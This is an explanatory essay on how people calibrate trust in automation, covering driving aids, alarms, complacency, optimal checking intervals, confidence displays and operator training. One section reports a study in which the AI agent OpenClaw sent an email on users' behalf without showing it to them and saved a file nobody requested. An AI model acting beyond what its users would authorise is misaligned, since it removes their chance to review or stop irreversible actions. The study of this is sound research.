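The driving aid from the earlier example keeps its lane correctly in 98% of cases in clear weather and 70% in rain. It brakes correctly in 95% of cases in clear weather and 85% in rain. Suppose that the driver succeeds by hand at either task in 90% of cases in any weather, and knows this. Suppose also that the four combinations of task and weather are equally common, that all errors are equally serious, and that the driver uses the aid wherever their trust in it exceeds 90%.

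| Driver's trust in the aid | When the driver uses it | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 87% for everything | Never | 90% |
| 91% for everything | Always | 87% |
| 96.5% in clear weather, 77.5% in rain | In clear weather | 93.25% |
| Correct for each function and weather | In clear weather | 93.25% |

The driver who trusts everything at 87% is right about the aid's average but gets no benefit from the aid. Raising that trust by four points reverses all four decisions and makes the result worse, because the driver now uses the aid in the rain. A driver with a single level of trust can't do better than 90%, because they must either reject the aid in clear weather or accept it in rain.

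The third driver distinguishes only the weather. This driver's trust is wrong by 4.5 points on average, but the errors do no harm because trust is on the correct side of 90% in every case. A small error when trust and self-confidence are close can matter more than a large error when they are far apart. Researchers who report only the average size of people's errors can't tell which errors would change a decision.

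The starting mode would affect success if drivers switched only for a large enough advantage. Suppose the fourth driver, whose trust is correct throughout, switches modes only to gain at least ten points. If the aid is off when the car starts, the driver will never switch it on, because its largest advantage is eight points, and success will stay at 90%. If the aid is on, the driver will switch it off only for lane keeping in rain, and success will be 92%.

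### Misjudged self-confidence

Correct trust in the aid is also of limited use to drivers who misjudge their own skill. In the next table, the driver's trust is correct and actual skill stays at 90%, but self-confidence varies.

| Self-confidence | What the driver uses the aid for | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Nothing | 90% |
| 97% | Lane keeping in clear weather | 92% |
| 90% (correct) | Both functions in clear weather | 93.25% |
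| 80% | Everything except lane keeping in rain | 92% |
| 60% | Everything | 87% |

People can misjudge their own ability relative to automation. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in their own ability than in automation that performed exactly as well. The experimenters had based the automation on the participants' own behaviour.

In another study, students were more self-confident than pilots and less inclined to give tasks to automation, which they tended to distrust. Lee and See report that the researcher attributed the difference to the pilots' familiarity with automation.

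Lee and See also describe a study of a navigation aid for drivers. The aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one. The comparison with self-confidence predicts the larger drop in reliance, since a driver who knows the streets needs less reason to ignore the aid, but it does not explain why trust also fell further. Perhaps drivers who knew the city could better tell how bad the advice was.

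### Workload, effort and risk

A high workload can affect the decision to rely on automation in two ways. It can make people worse at the task, so that automation they would normally reject becomes the better choice. A driver who normally brakes correctly in 90% of cases might manage only 80% while looking for an exit at a complicated junction, and would then do better with the aid even in rain, when it brakes correctly in 85%. Workload can also make attention more valuable elsewhere. A driver who still brakes correctly in 90% of cases might use the aid anyway to avoid missing the exit.

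The first effect depends on whether people notice that their performance has suffered. In Patton's warehouse experiment, making the task harder did not increase people's use of automation, but it did not change their self-confidence either. The ship-detection task had four levels of difficulty, and people's use of automation differed between the easiest and the hardest. In a third experiment, perceived workload and changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence both influenced people's use of automation.

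That difference also doesn't show how high either rating is. It is the same for a driver who rates the aid at 9 and themselves at 8 as for one who gives ratings of 3 and 2, although only the first has good options. Lee and See report that drivers with little trust in automated hazard signs and little confidence in themselves were in a "double-bind" that increased their workload.

Even excellent automation can be a poor choice if it takes too much effort to engage. If an aid takes 20 seconds to set up and saves four seconds a minute, it is worth using only on a job that lasts more than five minutes. An operator who does a three-minute job by hand may trust the aid completely, and an experimenter would be wrong to count this as disuse.

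Risk matters because some errors usually do more harm than others. In clear weather, the driving aid fails to brake correctly in 5% of cases and the driver in 10%. Suppose a failure by the driver does one unit of harm, and a failure of the aid does three because the driver is not ready to respond. The expected harm per 100 cases is then 15 units with the aid and 10 without it. The driver should therefore brake manually, even though they correctly believe that the aid brakes more reliably.

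Parasuraman and Riley likewise list trust, mental workload and risk among the influences on the use of automation. They warn that use is difficult to predict because these influences interact and people differ widely.

### Acting on an alarm and relying on silence

People depend on an alarm by acting when it sounds and by feeling free to do nothing when it is silent. The researcher Joachim Meyer calls the first compliance and the second reliance, a narrower meaning of "reliance" than the usual one.

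The alarm from the earlier example catches 99 of the 100 dangers in 100,000 checks but also sounds in 1% of safe cases. There is danger only 9% of the time when it sounds, and about once in 99,000 checks when it is silent. One level of trust cannot fit both cases, so a well-calibrated operator trusts the alarm's silence almost completely and its warnings very little.

A less sensitive alarm might catch 80 of the 100 dangers and sound falsely in only 0.1% of safe cases. Its warnings would then be right 44% of the time, but about one in 5,000 silent checks would miss a danger. This makes the warnings more trustworthy but the silence less so. Whether the alarm is better overall depends on how much harm missed dangers and needless responses cause.

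Operators may also be right to act on a warning they expect to be false. If checking the gauge takes ten seconds and missing a real danger would destroy the plant, a 9% chance of danger is ample reason to check.

Patton reports that missed dangers make people less willing to do nothing while the alarm is silent, while false alarms make them slower or less likely to act on a warning. Consistent with the effect of false alarms, Abe and colleagues found that drivers braked more slowly after them. The two effects are not entirely separate, however, because false alarms in the eight-gauge experiment reduced both compliance and reliance.

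### Sending an email and finding a file

People may also hold back from relying on a system because they want to decide for themselves whether an action goes ahead. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied this with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech, none of whom had used OpenClaw before, gave it five tasks. After each task, they rated its success, their trust in OpenClaw and how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, all on a scale from 1 to 5.

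| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which files to submit for an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted to approve the email significantly more than any other task. They trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with any other task except the schedule. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted to see it first. One student admitted telling the agent to send it, but still thought a person should have reviewed it because there might have been something to add or leave out.

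Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", which they define as regret that an agent went beyond what the user would have authorised, even if it did the job well. In one respect the term fits the schedule task better than the email task, because the agent saved a schedule file that nobody had asked for, which surprised eight students. In the email task, the agent did what the task required, but the students wanted a last chance to stop it.

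The students gave the agent its lowest success rating for the email, so doubts about its competence may explain some of the fall in trust. Those doubts explain the wish to approve much less well. The success rating fell by 0.5 from the deadline task to the schedule, and the wish to approve fell slightly too. The success rating fell by a similar 0.6 from the schedule to the email, but the wish to approve rose by 2.1.

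Someone might trust an agent equally with two actions but want to approve only one of them beforehand, because a mistake in that one would do more harm. Suppose a student expects the agent to be right 95% of the time both at finding a date and at writing an email. A wrong date takes a minute to correct, while a wrong email leads to an hour of explanation and embarrassment. Without review, the expected loss is three seconds for the date and three minutes for the email. If a review takes 30 seconds and catches the errors, it is worthwhile only for the email.

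Responsibility may be another reason, since the email goes out under the student's name. Lee and See discuss an experiment in which operators could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when the partner was a machine. Lee and See similarly suggest that operators may have felt they shared the final responsibility when they delegated to a person, but not when they delegated to a machine.

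The student study cannot show which feature of the email task mattered. The email was the only task in which the agent's action reached another person, and the only one in which the student could not undo what the agent did. The assignment check had the highest stakes, but the agent only identified the files and left the submission to the student. High stakes alone, then, did not make students want to approve the agent's action. Task order may also have mattered, because every student did the tasks in the same order, with the email second.

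The sample was small and came from one department at one university, and the students used a version of one agent that sent emails without showing them to the students first. The email went to a test account, and the students said what they wanted without having to choose between approving actions and saving time. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical users to be at least as cautious. That is plausible, but computer science students may also know more about how such agents fail. The researchers propose an experiment that separately varies whether an action can be undone and whether anyone else sees it. It could begin by letting some students recall their email for an hour after the agent sends it.

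## How much checking is enough

People who hand a task to a system still have to decide how often to check it. An operator who leaves a pump in automatic might check its flow every ten minutes or every four hours. Muir and Moray found that operators checked automation less often when they trusted it more. That is sensible if the trust is warranted, since watching a machine that almost never fails takes time from other work.

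Complacency means checking a system less often than is optimal, given how often it fails, how much effort checking takes, and how much harm a missed failure would do. The best-known experiments on complacency used a simpler measure, the number of failures that people missed.

### Missed failures in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

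After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people using one with alternating reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had made people complacent when they had other work to do.

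Lee and See report that later experiments with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults had the same result, which suggests that it wasn't due to inexperienced participants or unrealistically frequent failures.

In one experiment, people took over monitoring the engines for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards they detected substantially more of its failures than people who had never taken over. Taking over may have made them more watchful, or the practice may have taught them what a failure looks like.

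### People who score high on complacency

If complacency is a personal tendency, a questionnaire might identify the people who have it. Singh and colleagues (1993), in *Individual differences in monitoring failures of automation*, gave 24 non-pilots a similar simulation and the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, which measures a general tendency to trust automation. According to Lee and See, when reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of the automation failures and low scorers 18.7%, the opposite of what we would expect if the scale predicted complacency.

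Singh and colleagues also found the opposite relationship among the high scorers alone, where people with higher scores detected fewer failures, with a correlation of -0.42. Both results could be true if people with moderately high scores did best, but the groups were too small to establish such a pattern. If half of the 24 people counted as high scorers, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation would run from about -0.80 to +0.20. Singh and colleagues describe the relationship as modest. They also found that people who felt more energetic detected more failures at first when reliability was constant.

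Lee and See compare the 53.4% with research on trust between people. People who readily trust others are no more gullible than those who don't, and in one study they were better at predicting who would prove trustworthy. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may also be better at adjusting their trust to what automation can do, but say this needs more research. A more mundane explanation is that people's general attitude to automation reveals little about how they will watch one gauge.

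### What an ideal observer would miss

In *Attention and complacency*, published around 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a failure does not prove a person was complacent. A person with several displays can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss failures that appear while they are looking elsewhere. To show complacency, a researcher must establish the optimal rate of checking and show that the person checks less often.

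An invented example shows how much an ideal observer can miss. A person is steering while an automated routine monitors a gauge, and the routine misses one fault every ten minutes on average. Half of these missed faults show on the gauge for 10 seconds and half for 60 seconds. Each look at the gauge takes one point off the person's score through steering errors, and each fault the person catches adds 50 points.

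| Time between looks | Cost of looks per ten minutes | Faults caught | Points earned per ten minutes | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 60 | 100% | 50.0 | -10.0 |
| 30 seconds | 20 | 67% | 33.3 | +13.3 |
| 60 seconds | 10 | 58% | 29.2 | +19.2 |
| 120 seconds | 5 | 29% | 14.6 | +9.6 |
| Never looks | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The best strategy is to check once a minute, even though this misses 42% of the faults. Someone who checks every 30 seconds catches more faults but does worse overall, so an experimenter who counted only missed faults would wrongly rank that person higher.

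If the person had no steering to do, looking at the gauge wouldn't distract from anything, and the best strategy would be to watch it all the time. An ideal observer would therefore detect failures very efficiently, as people did in the flight simulation when monitoring was their only task. Rare faults make the experiment more realistic but frequent checking less worthwhile, so the repeat with infrequent faults is also weaker evidence than it seems.

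### The best interval between checks

Many failures persist until somebody notices them, so the important question is how long they go unnoticed. Suppose a pump's automatic mode sometimes fails without any alarm. A check costs k, failures occur at a rate of r per hour, and an undetected failure costs a per hour. If the operator checks every t hours, checking costs k/t per hour. A failure goes undetected for t/2 hours on average, so undetected failures cost about rat/2 per hour. The total cost per hour is:

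k/t + rat/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

t = √(2k / (ra))

This approximation works when failures are rare compared with checks. Suppose a check costs $1 of the operator's time (k = 1), the pump fails once every ten hours on average (r = 0.1), and a failure wastes $20 of milk an hour (a = 20). The best interval between checks is then one hour. For a pump that fails a quarter as often, it is two hours. Checking every two hours is therefore complacent with the first pump but optimal with the second.

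In 2003 Moray called an operator who checks less often than the optimum complacent, one who checks more often sceptical, and one who checks at the optimal rate "eutactic". Lee and See mention that people with several tasks may miss failures because their monitoring is eutactic rather than because they trust the automation too much.

The cost rises fairly slowly as the checking interval moves away from the optimum. Checking the first pump every two hours costs $2.50 an hour instead of the optimal $2, or 25% more, and checking it every half hour costs the same $2.50. An interval 50% too long adds only about 8%. Only a large departure from the optimum would matter much to the plant, and a researcher would find it hard to distinguish a small one from an error in estimating the costs.

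### Why someone might check too rarely

An operator who checks the first pump every two hours may have any of several reasons:

- The operator thinks that the pump fails once every 40 hours instead of once every ten.
- The operator thinks that a failure wastes $5 of milk an hour instead of $20.
- A check really takes the operator $4 worth of time, because the gauge is in another room.

Each of these makes two hours the best interval from the operator's point of view. Only the first is overtrust, so a researcher cannot infer overtrust from complacent checking alone. Even the overtrust could be justified by the evidence the operator has. A pump that fails once every ten hours on average has about a 14% chance of running for 20 hours without failing, and an operator who has seen only those 20 hours has good reason to think it more reliable than it is.

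In the third case the operator isn't complacent, because two hours really is the best interval when a check costs $4. The way to get more frequent checks is to move the gauge. This supports another part of Moray and Inagaki's argument, that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about the use of the word in accident investigations).

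Aerossurance describes a 2012 paper in which Gemma Innes-Jones wanted investigators to replace the label with two questions. Did the person fail to see the risk, or did they see it and accept it? In the pump example, the first question concerns the operator's beliefs about r and a, and the second concerns how the operator weighs the possible loss against the effort of checking.

Investigators use the label "complacency" freely. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch examined accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005 and classified 75% of them under "complacency and over familiarity". In 2015, a team near Doncaster walked back along an open line in the morning without trouble, assumed it would be safe again after lunch, and had a near miss. These workers were judging the danger of trains, not automation, but they drew a similar conclusion from past success. If one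 such walk in 100 led to a near miss, the other 99 would pass without incident, so a single safe walk is almost no evidence that the next will be safe.

A category that covers three quarters of cases does little to explain why some crews have accidents and others don't. Investigators also see only the cases where something went wrong. An operator who checks far too rarely is just as complacent if the system never fails, and one who checks at the best rate will still sometimes miss a failure.

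### Where to look next

Someone with several things to watch may be unable to keep to a fixed timetable, because other work delays some of the checks. *A mathematical model for dynamic allocation of visual attention* (Inagaki and Moray, 2001) examines how attention should move from moment to moment.

An example, separate from their model, shows why the timing of past checks matters. A plant has the first pump, which fails once every 10 hours, and a heater that fails once every 40 hours. Either failure wastes $20 an hour. The operator checked the pump 20 minutes ago and the heater 100 minutes ago, and has time to check only one now. The chance of a failure since the last check is about 3.3% for the pump and 4.2% for the heater. The operator should therefore check the heater, even though it is four times as reliable and the operator rightly trusts it more.

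Over a whole day, the operator would check the pump about twice as often as the heater, but someone who saw only that one look might think the operator mistrusted the heater. To infer trust from checking, a researcher therefore needs a record long enough to separate the effect of the operator's opinion of each machine from the effect of the time since the last look.

### Replies and better measurements

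Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey answered the criticism in a 2010 review. They largely accepted that calling someone complacent requires a standard, and defined complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than some standard or optimal value, with an observable effect on performance. They kept the concept and pointed to newer studies that recorded where people looked or which information they opened, instead of only counting missed failures.

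This definition is narrower than Moray's in that somebody who checks too rarely, but without consequence, would not count. It is also looser, because "some standard" need not be the optimum. In experiments by Manzey's group, people ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers worked out which readings a person would need to confirm each diagnosis, then counted how many of those readings people opened before acting.

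That method gives a clear standard, but fully checking every diagnosis may not be optimal. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time, a wrong diagnosis wastes 100 seconds, and a full check takes ten seconds and always catches the error. Checking every diagnosis would take ten seconds each time and save only five on average, so a person who never checked would do best. If a wrong diagnosis wasted 1,000 seconds, the same ten-second check would save 50 seconds on average, and a person who never checked would be complacent.

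*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* examines how much checking is enough in a flight simulation with one automated task. Its model assigns a penalty to how people divide their attention and identifies the best strategy. The researchers found that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, then used the model to assess people's behaviour in an earlier experiment.

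This result is compatible with the formula for the pump, in which the best interval depends on the failure rate, because in some tasks the best interval stays the same over a wide range of failure rates. If every fault in the gauge example lasted exactly 10 seconds, a person should look either every 10 seconds or never. Looking would cost more than it earned if there were one fault every ten minutes, but the best interval would be 10 seconds whether there were two faults or twenty in that time.

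People using automation with constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently than they would have under the model's strategy, but their efficiency improved over time. The researchers argue that this improvement is inconsistent with complacency as the cause of the poor monitoring. If growing trust had been making people neglect the automated task, their monitoring should have become less efficient.

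That is a good argument against the explanation that people steadily relax as they see the automation succeed. But it doesn't show that they were checking often enough, because they could start out checking much too rarely and improve while still falling short. Large losses also don't show whether people checked too often or too rarely, because either error can cause them.

The model also makes it hard to explain the original results entirely as optimal behaviour. If the best strategy is the same at every level of reliability, people who faced constant reliability should have checked in the same way as people who faced alternating reliability. The two groups detected very different numbers of failures, so it is unlikely that both were checking optimally. The group with constant reliability may have been complacent, or the group with alternating reliability may have been sceptical and neglected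 its other tasks. Both groups may also have looked equally often but noticed different amounts. Records of where people looked and how well they did at every task would help to separate these explanations.

Any standard also depends on what the experimenter counts as a loss. In the gauge example, a fault was worth 50 looks. If participants thought it was worth only 10, they would lose at least as much by looking as they gained by catching faults, and never looking would be the best strategy by their own values. Researchers can reduce this problem by paying people a stated amount for each part of the task, so that everyone knows how much money they lose by missing a failure or neglecting the steering.

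*Modeling the Interplay Between Human Trust and Monitoring* (2022) examines how trust affects monitoring but does not set a standard for how much monitoring is enough. Participants supervised a robot worker online. The researchers tested whether participants' trust was correlated with their monitoring, then built models that estimate how likely a person with a given level of trust is to monitor the robot. A designer could use these estimates to predict when supervisors will stop monitoring. To judge whether they should stop, the designer would also need to know how often the robot fails and how serious its failures are.

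### A separate rate for each function and condition

A person who uses one system for several functions needs to check each at a different rate, and the rates may change with the conditions. On a hypothetical ship, the position receiver fails once every 1,000 hours and the automatic steering once every 4,000. Checking either takes one unit of effort. In open ocean, an undetected failure does harm equivalent to only 20 units of effort an hour, because the crew has plenty of room to correct the course. Near shoals, the harm is 2,000 units an hour. An officer checks both functions every four hours wherever the ship is.

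| Function and place | Best interval | Cost per hour at best interval | Cost per hour, checking every 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, open ocean | 10 hours | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Steering, open ocean | 20 hours | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Position, near shoals | 1 hour | 2.00 | 4.25 |
| Steering, near shoals | 2 hours | 1.00 | 1.25 |

This officer is sceptical in open ocean, checking both functions too often, and complacent near shoals, checking both too rarely. Checking every four hours is wrong in every row, but some of the errors are much more serious than others. If the ship spends equal time in the two places, about four fifths of the avoidable loss comes from checking the position too rarely near shoals.

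The receiver and the steering are as reliable near shoals as in open ocean. An officer whose trust perfectly matched their reliability would still need to check them ten times as often near land, because a failure there does 100 times as much damage. So to decide how often to check, the officer needs both well-calibrated trust and knowledge of how much damage a failure would do in each place.

The total number of checks on a voyage doesn't show whether an officer checked at the right rate in each place. An officer following the best intervals would make 0.15 checks an hour in open ocean and 1.5 near shoals, or 0.825 on average over equal time in each. An officer who made 0.825 checks an hour everywhere would make the same total number of checks, but too many in open ocean and too few near shoals.

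The number of checks is also a poor guide if the checks can't detect the failure. A rough calculation suggests how often the Royal Majesty's officers should have compared its navigation system with the Loran-C. The system had been dependable for three and a half years, which gives an assumed rate of one failure in 30,000 hours. The grounding cost about $7 million after 34 hours of drift, or roughly $200,000 an hour. If each walk to the chart room to read the Loran-C cost $3 of an officer's time, the best interval between checks would be just under an hour. If failures were ten times rarer, it would be about three hours. These figures are crude, since the loss came all at once at the end and one accident is a poor basis for a failure rate. But a comparison with the Loran-C every few hours would have revealed the error long before the ship reached Nantucket.

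The officers plotted their position every hour, which was close to the best interval, but plotting more often would not have helped because the coordinates came from the GPS receiver itself.

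## Displays and training that make trust more precise

A clear message on the main console that the satellite signal was gone would have helped the Royal Majesty's officers more than extra plots. It would have given them a reason to mistrust the ship's displayed position but not its steering. Lee and See want designers to aim for this kind of precision, with appropriate rather than greater trust as the goal. They advise showing users how a system's past performance depends on the situation and helping them recognise which situation they are in.

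In the earlier driving-aid examples, the driver trusts lane keeping and braking at 87% in all weathers, and succeeds in 90% of cases when driving by hand. Suppose a message from the manufacturer raises or lowers this trust by ten points in the conditions it mentions.

| Message | Average error in trust | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 90% |
| The aid is better than you think | 10.5 | 87% |
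| The aid is worse than you think | 13.5 | 90% |
| It is worse than you think in rain | 8.5 | 90% |
| It is better in clear weather and worse in rain | 4.5 | 93.25% |

General praise again does harm, because it makes the driver use the aid in rain. The driver was already refusing to use the aid, so neither a general warning nor a warning about rain changes any decision, and the general warning also makes the driver's trust less accurate. Only the message that raises trust in clear weather and lowers it in rain helps the driver.

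Many display features raise trust without showing what the system can do. Lee and See cite experiments in which a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and more realistic images made people rely more on automated target cues. Pilots were also more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. But designers can also use appearance to show which information is reliable. In another experiment, the brightness of each source indicated its reliability, and people gave more weight to the reliable sources. Lopez and colleagues tried to help people judge the parts of a system separately by giving components different voices.

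### Capable systems and systems people can judge

Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from "trustable" automation, which people can trust to the right degree. The two can conflict, because the best performance sometimes requires algorithms that are very hard to understand. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice, but leave the question of when to future research.

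A rough calculation gives some idea. Suppose a complex aid is right 95% of the time, and its users cannot spot its errors, so they always follow it. A simpler aid is right 90% of the time, but its users spot a share s of its errors and then do the task by hand, with 90% success. If they never reject a correct answer, their overall success rate is:

90% + 10% × s × 0.9

This exceeds 95% if users spot more than about 56% of the simpler aid's errors. But if the complex aid improves to 99%, the simpler one can at best match it, and only if users spot every error. The argument for simplicity is therefore strongest when the complex system still makes a fair number of mistakes.

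People who understand a system better may not catch more of its errors. Lee and See recommend showing users a system's intermediate results, but Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who received more information about how a model worked were worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes. The experimenters suggested that the extra information had overloaded the participants.

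### Live displays of confidence

A system that estimates its own chance of being right can show the user that estimate in each case. The user should then trust the system more when the estimate is high and less when it is low, instead of relying on its average reliability every time.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested the effect of showing pilots how confident an automated aid was. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Its advice needs to be right because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for opposite responses. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

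Pilots with the live display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) gives further details. The aid's overall reliability was 70%, and pilots who knew only that figure made about twice as many errors on the main task. They were also more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when they were busy.

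An invented example shows how a live display of an aid's confidence could help. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time when its confidence is high and 50% when it is low, and the two are equally common. A pilot who is right 65% of the time alone, and who knows only the aid's 70% average, does best by always following it. With the display, the pilot can follow the aid only when its confidence is high, which raises the success rate from 70% to 77.5%. A pilot who is right only 40% of the time alone gains nothing from the display, because the aid is more accurate than the pilot even when its confidence is low.

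The pilots also had to watch a panel for equipment failures, and both groups missed all of them. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the live display needed no extra attention. Price points out that the result can't show this, because the group without the display caught no failures, so the group with it could not have done worse.

Price also describes a 2009 experiment by Spain and Bliss in which people searched for targets with an aid that reported 75%, 50% or 25% confidence. They followed the aid more often when it reported 75%. Spain and Bliss also told people that the aid was either an expert or a novice, and people trusted the "expert" more, although only the instructions differed. The confidence figures helped people judge when to rely on the aid, while the label raised or lowered their trust in it overall.

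In Price's own experiment, people chose a prescription drug plan with help from an aid that recommended one. Price compared several ways of showing the aid's confidence, including facial expressions, with no display. None of the displays made a difference to trust or performance.

One possible reason is the relation between confidence and accuracy. In Spain and Bliss's experiment, higher confidence went with better advice. Price examined what people would do when confidence and reliability diverged, and people have little reason to use a figure that does not track accuracy. With immediate feedback, people can learn to correct for confidence that is consistently too high or too low, as they did in the coloured-dots experiment, but no correction can make an uninformative figure useful. Because accurate confidence estimates are difficult to produce, Price recommends testing any confidence display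 against a group without one before building it.

### Describing the problem or giving an order

A status display shows the pilot what is wrong and leaves the response to the pilot, while a command display shows the pilot what to do. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* compares the two in an experiment on icing. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display, and nine had no aid. Each flew 20 simulated approaches.

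Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling of the ice. Inaccurate information made them do worse than pilots with no aid, especially with the command display. This may be because a pilot who reads "ice on the tail" can compare it with how the aircraft is behaving, while an instruction gives the pilot less to check.

By contrast, pilots in the take-off experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, who had only a second or two to decide, did better with a display that showed "Go" or "Abort". Commands like these save time, but users can catch errors more easily when the display gives a description instead. Designers therefore have to consider how often the aid is wrong and whether the user has time to check it.

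### Information before and during an automated drive

Users can also learn about a system's faults before they use it. In a driving simulator experiment, 47 people played a game on a tablet while an automated car drove them along a motorway. Beforehand, the experimenters told about half of them that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop at the roadside. This group also experienced such a stop during practice. The experimenters told the others only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

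Some people in each group then experienced a malfunction during the drive. Among those who had not received the explanation, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 on a scale from 1 to 7, then recovered to 5.55. Among those who had, trust did not change significantly, going from 5.75 to 5.67 and then to 5.83. Learning about the fault in advance had not significantly lowered initial trust either.

This makes sense because a driver who already expects an occasional stop learns little from seeing one. But the evidence is limited. Only 11 people without the explanation and 12 with it experienced the malfunction, and the experimenters tested each group's change in trust separately instead of comparing the two changes. They also asked about trust in the car as a whole, so their results show steadier trust but not more specific trust. It would have been more revealing to ask whether informed drivers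 became warier when a white lorry was ahead.

In a related experiment, the car alerted drivers when it had reached its limits and they had to take over. Average trust among the 31 drivers fell from about 5.5 to 5.3 after the first request, then recovered. After a second request near the end of the drive, trust fell by 0.5 to 0.7 points and did not recover before the experiment ended.

A request to take over shows the driver where an automated car's competence ends, and a car that makes the request in time is working as designed. Drivers could reasonably conclude that the car handles fewer situations than they had thought, but that they can trust it more to detect when they need to take over. A single trust score can't show whether they drew both conclusions.

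### Training on when an aid is reliable

Training can teach people which conditions to look for. In the terms of Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman's model, it teaches them how evidence about the situation should change their prediction of what the system will do.

Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, gave this kind of training to air traffic controllers, who used an automated tool to help detect aircraft on course to come too close to each other. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "free flight" scenarios, where some aircraft departed from their flight plans. Before the experiment, Masalonis told one group that the tool would be less reliable in those scenarios.

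The trained controllers did trust the tool less in free flight, but their overall performance was no better. They reported more real conflicts and more false ones, which means they had become more willing to report a conflict without becoming better at recognising one.

Suppose there are 20 real conflicts among 100 pairs of aircraft. A controller who catches 16 of them and wrongly reports four safe pairs might, after such a shift, catch 18 and wrongly report nine. Correct judgements would fall from 92 to 89, but catching two more conflicts could justify that in air traffic control, where a missed conflict can kill people. However, a general instruction to be more cautious might have produced the same change.

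The trained controllers were also more likely to say they accepted the tool's judgements without question, even though the training was about its weakness. Masalonis considers this generally appropriate, because the tool was usually right. Perhaps knowing where the tool was weak made them more comfortable relying on it elsewhere. Among untrained controllers, those who trusted the tool more also accepted its judgements more readily, but there was no such relationship among trained controllers.

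Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, tested similar training on 16 people with no experience of managing air traffic. Participants rerouted aircraft around storms, trying to choose the route with the best score for weather, congestion and delay. An aid recommended one or more routes, and participants could also explore the likely results of each route themselves. Half received extra training on how the aid produced its recommendations and when those would be reliable.

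The training improved performance only when people were also busy with other tasks. With a low workload, both groups had time to compare the routes themselves, so knowing when to trust the aid was less useful. People with a high workload had to decide which recommendations to accept without fully checking them, and the trained group did better. The groups were small, but the result is consistent with the purpose of calibrated trust, which is to guide people when they can't check everything. It also suggests that researchers who test such training on people with plenty of time may wrongly conclude that it is useless.

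### Warnings that do not separate cases

Participants in both training experiments were told about conditions they could recognise. Many warnings about AI say only that the system makes mistakes, or describe a weakness without showing which cases it affects.

Ventura and colleagues compared five introductions to the AI that assessed skin lesions. One gave no examples, and three gave examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. The fifth also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction.

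People who saw the fifth introduction understood the limitation better than the other participants did. But their trust differed reliably only from that of people who saw no examples, and only when they rated individual cases. Once Ventura and colleagues accounted for differences such as general readiness to trust, the introductions had no effect on trust in the AI system as a whole. It also made no difference whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions.

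The cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. Ventura and colleagues measured how far each person's case ratings were from six measures of the AI's performance. On average, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in this gap, and the introduction added about 3%.

The warning may have had a small effect partly because someone who learns that blurring can change a prediction still doesn't know which of the next 15 photographs has a misleading prediction. Everyone also saw a reliability score with each case, which gave them more specific information. The averaged ratings cannot show whether the warning helped people distinguish good predictions from bad ones.

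A vivid warning can also lower a person's trust in everything a system does. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from language models. After seeing an example in the survey, one person wrote that every answer they had ever received from an AI now made them feel insecure. Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to stop using it altogether.

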